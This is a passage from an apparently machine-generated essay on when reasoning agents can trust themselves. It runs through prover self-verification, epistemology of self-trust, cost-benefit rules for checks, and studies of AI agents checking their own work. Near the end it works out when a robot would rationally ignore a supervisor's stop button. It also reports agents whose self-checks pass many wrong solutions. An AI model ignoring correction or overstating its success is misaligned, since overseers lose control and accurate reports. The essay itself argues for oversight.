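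A sceptic could say that neither result answers the original question. A contradiction in ordinary HOL would also be a contradiction in HOL with an extra axiom, so anyone who doubts ordinary HOL should doubt the extended version at least as much. Harrison replies that the proofs cover most of the mistakes people worry about. Almost all the programming bugs in HOL systems had involved the renaming of variables, and they caused contradictions with or without the axiom of infinity. A proof about the weaker logic would therefore very likely expose them.

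His proof left out the kernel's rules for making definitions, and it described the code in a simplified form that assumed, for example, that every function finishes. In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues added the rules for definitions and produced a verified kernel. That work led to Candle, a version of HOL Light that runs on CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler. According to *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover*, Candle's developers used a different prover, HOL4, to prove that every fact the machine code exports as a theorem is valid in higher-order logic.

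Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) had a purpose closer to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's. They built a principle that connects HOL with a copy of itself inside HOL, so that a reasoner can move between the two. They acknowledge that it "does not come for free"; like Harrison, they had to assume that something large enough exists to contain the copy.

In *HOL in HOL*, Benzmüller and Kirchner (2026) used the proof assistant Isabelle to identify exactly where the extra assumption becomes necessary. They compared two ways of requiring infinitely many objects. The first is an endless list of sentences: "there is at least 1 object", "there are at least 2 objects", and so on. The second is the mathematician Richard Dedekind's single axiom that some function gives different outputs for different inputs but never produces one particular object. Adding 1 is such a function on the natural numbers, since it never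 produces 0, but no such function exists on a finite collection.

Isabelle can prove the endless list consistent without an extra assumption, because any contradiction would use only finitely many of the sentences, and a large enough finite collection makes all of those true. This method fails for Dedekind's axiom, which isn't true of any finite collection. Benzmüller and Kirchner argue from Gödel's theorem that no other method would work without an extra assumption for the full logic, which includes Dedekind's axiom and an axiom of choice. They proved that logic consistent by adding set theory to Isabelle, which they needed only to show that Dedekind's axiom is consistent. Isabelle's ordinary logic was then enough to construct a model in which the axiom is true.

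For many purposes, a prover can certify a copy of its logic that leaves out one axiom. If the robot's engineers never need infinitely many objects, the weaker logic might be enough for them.

### What a self-proof is worth

If a prover proved the consistency of its own full logic without extra assumptions, nobody should be reassured, because Gödel's theorem implies that either the logic is inconsistent or the program has a bug.

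A prover's verification of its own code is better evidence, but a broken prover could also produce it. For example, the Collatz bug that the Lean Language Reference reported would have made "Lean's kernel has no bugs" no harder to prove than anything else. Reid's remark about asking a man whether he is honest applies here. Constable (2016, *FOM comment*) quotes Paulson as calling it "perverse" to trust provers for their own verification. Paulson concluded that people need to be able to read the proofs.

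Harrison considered whether HOL Light had accepted his results only because of a bug. He thought it unlikely that a bug nobody had noticed in any other work would appear in this proof. He also pointed out that HOL Light can export its proofs to Isabelle, which has a similar logic but a very different internal design.

Bayes' rule shows how much these replies matter. Suppose the engineers begin with a credence of 0.95 that their prover is sound, or odds of 19 to 1, and that it then accepts a proof that its own code is correct. (The likelihoods here are invented.)

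| How the engineers got the proof | How much likelier it is from a sound prover | Credence that the prover is sound |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system searched until the prover accepted something | No likelier | 0.95 |
| People wrote the proof in good faith, and a bug would usually have stopped them | 10 times | 0.995 |
| People wrote it, and a separately designed prover also accepted it | 200 times | 0.9997 |

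In the top row, the proof provides no support, because the AI system would also have found a way to satisfy a broken prover. In the middle row, most of the support comes from people having tried to prove the code correct, since they would probably have got stuck at a mistake. The bottom row provides the strongest support, but it depends on the two provers not sharing a fault, which neither can prove.

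## When an agent should rely on its own judgement

The robot's calculations need a starting assumption, such as a credence of 0.9 that its weight sensor works. It can't get that number from a self-confirming track record, and Löb's theorem keeps it from proving in general that its own reasoning is sound. Philosophers disagree about what could justify the starting assumption. Some hold that an agent may trust its basic faculties by default, others that it should examine them with the best faculties it has and accept the circularity, and others that it needs outside checks before it can trust them.

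### Trust by default

Thomas Reid treated the reliability of our faculties as a first principle, which people know directly rather than by inference. Alston's *Thomas Reid on Epistemic Principles* states the principle for the senses as the claim that perceptual beliefs about one's immediate surroundings are generally true. Reid thought people know such principles through a special faculty, common sense. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on circularity objects that the reliability of common sense is also in question. Using common sense to establish its own reliability would be like trusting a guru just because the guru claims to be reliable.

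Alston held that if someone believes there is a tree ahead because it looks that way, and has no strong reason to think otherwise, the belief is already justified. If it also needed a justified belief that looks are a reliable guide, that combination would need a further belief to support it, and so on without end. The requirements have to stop somewhere, and Alston saw no reason to add the first one.

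He also considered someone who wants "full reflective assurance", which means showing that every premise is justified. To show that the senses are reliable, this person cites beliefs based on what they have seen. To show that those beliefs are justified, they need a principle about when the way something looks justifies a belief about it. But that principle holds only if the senses are reliable, so the conclusion is now one of the premises. No basic faculty can pass this test, even if it is reliable.

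The philosopher Crispin Wright makes the most developed case for default trust, in his half of Wright and Davies's *On Epistemic Entitlement* (2004). He calls a claim a *cornerstone* for an area of belief if nobody could rationally claim a warrant for any belief in that area without a warrant for the claim itself. "I am not dreaming" is a cornerstone for everything a person believes from seeing it. Sceptics argue that nobody can get evidence for this claim, because any test might be part of the dream. Wright replies that this shows only that evidence is unavailable, and that there could still be a warrant that needs no evidence, which he calls an *entitlement*.

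In one of Wright's examples, Crusoe is starving on an island where the only food is a strange, brightly coloured fruit. He has no evidence that it is safe, but he should eat it. If it is edible he lives, and if it is poisonous he is no worse off than if he starved. Wright concludes that Crusoe is entitled to accept that the fruit is edible if two conditions hold. He must have no sufficient reason to believe it isn't, and acting as if he justifiably believed it was edible must turn out at least as well as the alternatives, whether or not it is. The same reasoning, which Wright takes from Hans Reichenbach, applies to learning from experience. If nature is regular, no method of prediction works better than learning from experience, and if it isn't, no other method will work either.

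Default trust also fits ordinary cases of knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement* notes that children and animals seem to know things about the world without ever reflecting on their faculties.

The main objection is that arguments like Crusoe's show that trust is useful but not that it is likely to be correct, since Crusoe's hunger doesn't make the fruit edible. Pedersen (2009), in *Entitlement, value and rationality*, asks whether a warrant that gives no reason to think the trust is correct has anything to do with knowledge, and considers the reply that trust can be the best strategy. Wright distinguishes accepting a claim from believing it, and allows that someone could follow the argument about experience while being very pessimistic, though he later qualifies this. He also worries about "leaching", in which beliefs that rest on mere acceptances are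 no better than acceptances themselves.

Crusoe's reasoning fits the robot badly, because he will die if he does nothing, while the robot can safely stand still. If the robot's camera doesn't work, relying on it to drive could injure someone, so trusting the camera is not the better choice in every case. Pedersen's *Entitlements, good and bad* describes another of Wright's versions of entitlement, which covers the basic claims that an inquiry depends on, as long as there is no sufficient reason to think them false. This version fits the robot, which could not investigate anything without trusting some of its parts. But it only permits the robot to start out trusting them, and doesn't determine whether its initial confidence should be 0.9 or 0.6.

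### Examining the faculties from inside

In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, Yudkowsky (2008) argues that no assumption should be exempt from questioning. He decides whether to trust his brain much as he would decide whether to trust anything else, by asking how well it works, on which problems, and whether its origin explains why it would work. He finds reasons for doubt, since natural selection shaped the brain for life on the savanna and not for mathematics. He also finds a reason for some confidence, since natural selection would have removed brains that were hopeless at learning from experience. He has to use his brain to work this out, but he sees no alternative.

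He distinguishes this from ordinary circular logic using the example of a sheet of paper with two sentences on it. The first is that everything on the sheet is true, and the second is that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. Believing the sheet would be circular, and nothing would explain how the second sentence came to match the facts. An account of how brains or cameras come to represent the world does explain how they match the facts, even though people need brains to understand it.

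The strongest argument for this approach is that it can uncover mistakes. Yudkowsky observes that people who leave a religion notice unanswered prayers while they still believe, and don't empty their minds before judging it. Similarly, the robot could use its weight sensor to find a fault in its camera, and then use the repaired camera to test the sensor.

The trouble is that a bad enough reasoner would also pass its own examination. Yudkowsky raises the case himself, by imagining minds that expect whatever has happened often to stop happening. Asked why they keep using a rule that never works, they reply: "Because it's never worked for us before!" A calculation shows how complete the deadlock is. Suppose that a rule has succeeded *s* times and failed *f* times. A standard estimate of the chance that it succeeds next time is

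$$\frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

A backwards robot uses *f* + 1 as the numerator instead. An ordinary robot whose method of prediction has been right 98 times out of 98 has a credence of 99/100 that the method will work next time. The backwards robot has the same credence in its own method if that method has been wrong 98 times out of 98.

Yudkowsky accepts that most randomly assembled minds would be wrong even if they were perfectly consistent, but he answers that natural selection produced human minds. For a software agent, engineers and their tests would have to take the place of natural selection. Their work is a good reason to expect that the agent doesn't reason backwards, but an agent that did could read the same test reports and draw the opposite conclusion.

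### Trust that has to be earned

The strictest view is that a source can give an agent knowledge only if the agent already knows, independently, that the source is reliable. This rules out the method of Roxanne, who tested her fuel gauge against its own readings. It also fits cases where the agent already doubts the source. Someone who suspects that their colour vision is faulty can't check it by looking at a tomato and noting that it is red, because the suspicion applies to that observation too.

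Van Cleve thought that this demand, taken literally, would keep an agent from ever getting started, since each outside check would need another check first. The ancient Greek sceptics knew this difficulty as the problem of the criterion.

An agent that reasons by probability can learn from an inspector without first knowing that she is reliable. Her report is evidence as long as she is more likely to report a fault when there is one than when there isn't, and her mistakes don't all have the same cause as the agent's. The agent still needs starting probabilities for how reliable the inspector is, so trust earned this way depends on a little trust by default.

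### What a broken robot would conclude

One possible fault is that the camera fails to detect half of all missing bottles, while everything else works. Another is that the inference program records every disagreement between the sensors as an agreement.

A robot with the bad camera is entitled to trust the camera until it has sufficient reason not to, and disagreements with the weight sensor will soon provide one. Both approaches work here, though a robot that examines itself will probably find the fault earlier because it looks for such disagreements.

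Neither approach works for the robot with the faulty inference program. It never gets a reason to doubt itself, so under Wright's conditions it stays entitled to its trust indefinitely. If it examines itself, it uses the same faulty program and finds perfect agreement. Alston conceded a similar problem with circular track records. If gazing into a crystal ball were reliable, its record could be used to show that it was, so the argument doesn't separate reliable sources from unreliable ones.

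An engineer who opens the crates by hand can find both faults. Telling the second robot about its fault wouldn't help, because its program would record her report as another agreement. But she can replace the program without convincing the robot. Outside checks therefore help with a badly broken agent because somebody else can act on the result. Every agent still has to start by trusting its own judgement by default, but its credence in its own reliability should be below 1, and it should expect other people to test it.

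### When a check is worth its cost

Most decisions about self-trust are less dramatic. An agent has finished a piece of work and has to decide whether to check it. Let *p* be the chance that the work contains an error, *d* the chance that a check would catch the error if there is one, *L* the cost of an error that gets through, and *c* the cost of the check. The check is worth making if

$$p \times d \times L > c$$

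Suppose the robot loads 2% of its pallets wrongly, a wrong pallet costs $1,000 if it reaches a customer, and a human inspector catches 80% of wrong pallets in time to fix them at little cost. An inspection is then worth 0.02 × 0.8 × $1,000, or $16, so the robot should request one if it costs $10. If the robot's error rate were 1%, an inspection would be worth only $8, and the robot should send the pallet without one. The break-even error rate is 1.25%.

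The robot should use the error rate for this pallet, given everything it knows. If its processor has been overheating and the chance of an error is 5%, the inspection is worth $40. If the robot is unsure of the rate, it can use an average. For example, if it thinks 1% and 3% are equally likely, the average is 2% and the inspection is again worth $16.

Doubt about the rate matters more over many pallets. Suppose the robot thinks 0.5% and 1.5% are equally likely. The average is 1%, so inspecting one pallet loses $2 on average. But if the robot knew that the rate was 1.5%, it would inspect every pallet and gain an average of $2 each time. Knowing the true rate would therefore be worth an average of $1 per pallet. Inspecting 1,000 pallets would lose about $2,000 on average, but if this revealed the true rate, the robot would gain an average of about $9,000 over the next 9,000 pallets.

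False alarms reduce the value of a check. If the error rate is 2%, the inspector also rejects 5% of good pallets, and unpacking one unnecessarily costs $100, then false alarms cost an average of $4.90 per pallet. This reduces the gain from the inspection from $6 to $1.10. If she rejected 10% of good pallets, the inspection would lose money.

The rule also determines when to stop inspecting. If we ignore false alarms, a pallet that has passed one inspection has a 0.4% chance of being wrong. A second, equally good and fully independent inspection would be worth about $3.25, less than it costs.

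An agent often has to choose between checking its own work and asking someone else. Suppose the robot can check a pallet itself for $1 but catches only 30% of its errors. That check gains $5 on average, compared with $6 for the inspector's. Using both gains $6.20 if they catch errors independently, but only $5 if the inspector would have caught everything the robot catches, because the robot's check then adds $1 in cost and catches nothing new.

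The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a doctor who has just diagnosed an embolism when someone reminds her that she hasn't slept for 36 hours. She could go over the case again or ask a colleague. Going over it again takes less effort, but she would be using the same tired judgement, so she would be least likely to catch the mistakes that tiredness causes. In the formula, *d* is the chance of catching the errors that the agent actually makes, and for a self-check it can be much lower than the agent expects.

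### How well AI agents check their own work

AI agents that work at a computer's command line constantly check their own work. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured how useful those checks are. They gave ten models the same 89 tasks, three times each, through the same simple interface, which did not tell the models to check anything. In one task, an agent had to complete a formal proof that *n* + *m* = *m* + *n*. It first applied an earlier result in the wrong direction, and the proof assistant rejected the attempt, so the agent changed that step and tried again.

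An agent's final answer doesn't show whether its checks were any good, so the researchers used three AI models to judge the record of each run. One of the three was also among the ten models under test. The judges found the point in each record where the agent first had a complete solution, and classified the result of its first round of checks after that. The researchers then repeated the agent's commands up to that point on a fresh machine and ran the official grader on the result, so that they could compare the agent's verdict with the grader's.

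The agents checked their first solution 99.5% of the time. When a check indicated an error, there was one in 93% of cases. But the checks caught only 61% of the wrong solutions, and the agents repaired only 49% of the errors they had caught. The table gives the results for five of the models and the average for all ten, in percent.

| Model | First solutions that were right | Wrong ones that checks caught | Solutions right among those that passed | Caught errors that the agent repaired | Final solutions that were right |
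|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12 | 70 | 30 | 24 | 27 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21 | 66 | 42 | 33 | 46 |
| GLM-5.2 | 45 | 54 | 63 | 76 | 79 |
| Opus-4.8 | 49 | 58 | 67 | 71 | 78 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49 | 50 | 64 | 75 | 79 |
| Average of all ten | 32 | 61 | 52 | 49 | 57 |

On average, only about half of the solutions that passed an agent's own checks were right, but the tasks were hard and only 32% of first solutions were right. Right solutions passed 90% of the time and wrong ones about 39%, so a pass still multiplied the odds that a solution was right by about 2.3. If the same rates applied to an agent that was right 98% of the time, a pass would raise its confidence in a solution from 98% to about 99.1%.

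The stronger models caught a smaller share of their errors than the weakest one did, probably because they rarely make obvious mistakes and the ones that remain are hard to see. But they were much better at repairs. GPT-5.5 caught and repaired about 37% of its wrong first solutions, compared with about 16% for Qwen3.5-9B. An agent that catches an error but can't repair it could still report the failure instead of handing in the work.

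These figures understate how much the agents eventually corrected, because they cover only the first round of checks. GPT-5.5 improved by 29 percentage points between its first and final solutions, and errors caught in that first round account for only about 19 points. The classifications are also imperfect. On 20 records that people reviewed, the AI judges each got all the labels right between 77% and 87% of the time. All ten models predate GPT-6, so the newest agents may do better.

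Checks seem to help most when they bring in information from outside the model. A proof assistant's error message, for example, doesn't depend on what the agent believes about its proof. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews studies in which models had to improve their answers by reflection alone. In some, the gains stopped after a few rounds, and in others the answers often got worse. Most of that evidence comes from models of 2023 and 2024, but it fits the pattern in the newer study, where agents could run their work and see the results.

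Asking a model the same question repeatedly is an easy way to estimate its confidence, but agreement among the answers can mislead. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the majority of 11 answers is right about 25% of the time. The majority of 101 is right only about 2% of the time, so taking more samples strengthens the apparent support for the wrong answer.

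*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) therefore adds a set of questions whose acceptable answers are already known. The method asks the model each question several times, takes the most common answer and counts how often that answer is acceptable. The resulting score, called the *reliability level*, ranged from 66.5% for the small model GPT-4.1-nano on a test of general knowledge to 96.8% for GPT-4.1 on a test of common misconceptions. These are older models, but the method works on any system that will answer questions. The score describes a model's performance on one kind of task, so it doesn't identify which individual answers are wrong, and it holds only if new questions resemble the test questions.

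Mouzouni also tested the shortcut of having a language model judge each answer once. The judge approved between 38% and 94% of the wrong answers, depending on the task and the models. An agent that relied on such a judge would not have a reliable outside check.

### Fallibility as a reason to accept correction

An agent that knows it makes mistakes seems to have a reason of its own to let others correct it. Suppose a robot is considering a shortcut across a loading bay. The shortcut saves $10 if it is safe and costs $1,000 if it isn't, and the robot estimates a 0.5% chance that it is unsafe. The robot should take it, because the expected gain is about $5. Then a supervisor presses the stop button. In the past, she has pressed it for 80% of unsafe shortcuts and 5% of safe ones. By Bayes' rule, the robot's estimate of the chance that the shortcut is unsafe rises to about 7.4%, and going ahead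 would now lose $65 on average. Stopping therefore serves the robot's own goals, and so does having a stop button that works.

Correction can also improve an agent's later work. In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues had a weaker model produce a first solution and a stronger one take over to check and repair it. They then trained the weaker model on the stronger one's part. Three models improved by 10 to 17 percentage points, compared with 1 to 9 points when the stronger model demonstrated the whole task. Both kinds of training included the stronger model's checks and repairs, so the weaker models apparently learned more from seeing it correct the kind of mistakes they make than from seeing it correct its own.

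The first objection is that the robot can lose this reason to accept correction. It stops because the button gives it information, so its willingness to stop depends on how much it thinks the supervisor knows that it doesn't. If its credence that the shortcut is unsafe were 0.01%, her signal would raise that only to 0.16%, and the robot would expect to gain $8 by ignoring her. It might also have watched her for years and concluded that it can predict every stop. For instance, it might believe that she stops it whenever the floor is wet, and that wet floors make no difference. It would then learn nothing from a stop that it fully expected.

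Such confidence is hard to justify. With these figures, the robot should ignore the button only if its credence that the shortcut is unsafe is below about 1 in 1,600. Starting from a uniform prior, it would need about 1,600 safe shortcuts in a row, under the same conditions, to reach that level. Its belief that it has nothing left to learn also comes from its own faculties, so it should recalibrate that belief against the record like any other. If it has been this confident 200 times and wrong twice, it should stop. A single stop that it failed to predict would also refute the belief that it can predict every stop.

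This only delays the problem. A robot with a long and excellent record could reasonably conclude that the supervisor's signal adds almost nothing. If the robot is right, ignoring her does little harm by its own standards. But she may want it to stop for reasons that its goals leave out, such as the comfort of people working nearby, just as the planner's specification left out people in the aisles. The robot would not learn that its goals were incomplete by gathering more evidence about whether shortcuts are safe.

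The second objection is more serious, because it applies to agents that need correction now. The argument works only for an agent that estimates its own errors accurately. A robot that has a 5% chance of choosing an unsafe shortcut, but believes the chance is 0.01%, will calculate correctly from that belief and ignore the button. This is a practical worry because, in the measurements of AI agents, the agents' own checks passed nearly four in ten of their wrong solutions. An agent that treated a pass as proof of success would see no reason to ask for help in those cases.

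An agent can also defer too much. A robot that gave way to every objection would be only as reliable as the least reliable person who could press the button. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if a known practical joker tells you with a smirk that your drink contains a hallucinogenic drug, it seems permissible to ignore him. Similarly, if a supervisor pressed the button at random half the time, whether or not a shortcut was safe, her signal would be no evidence that the shortcut was unsafe.

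Fallibility therefore gives an agent a reason to accept correction, but that reason is weakest when the agent is wrongly confident. The robot's engineers can let it request an inspection when it doubts itself, but they should connect the stop button directly to the motors so that the button works however confident the robot is.
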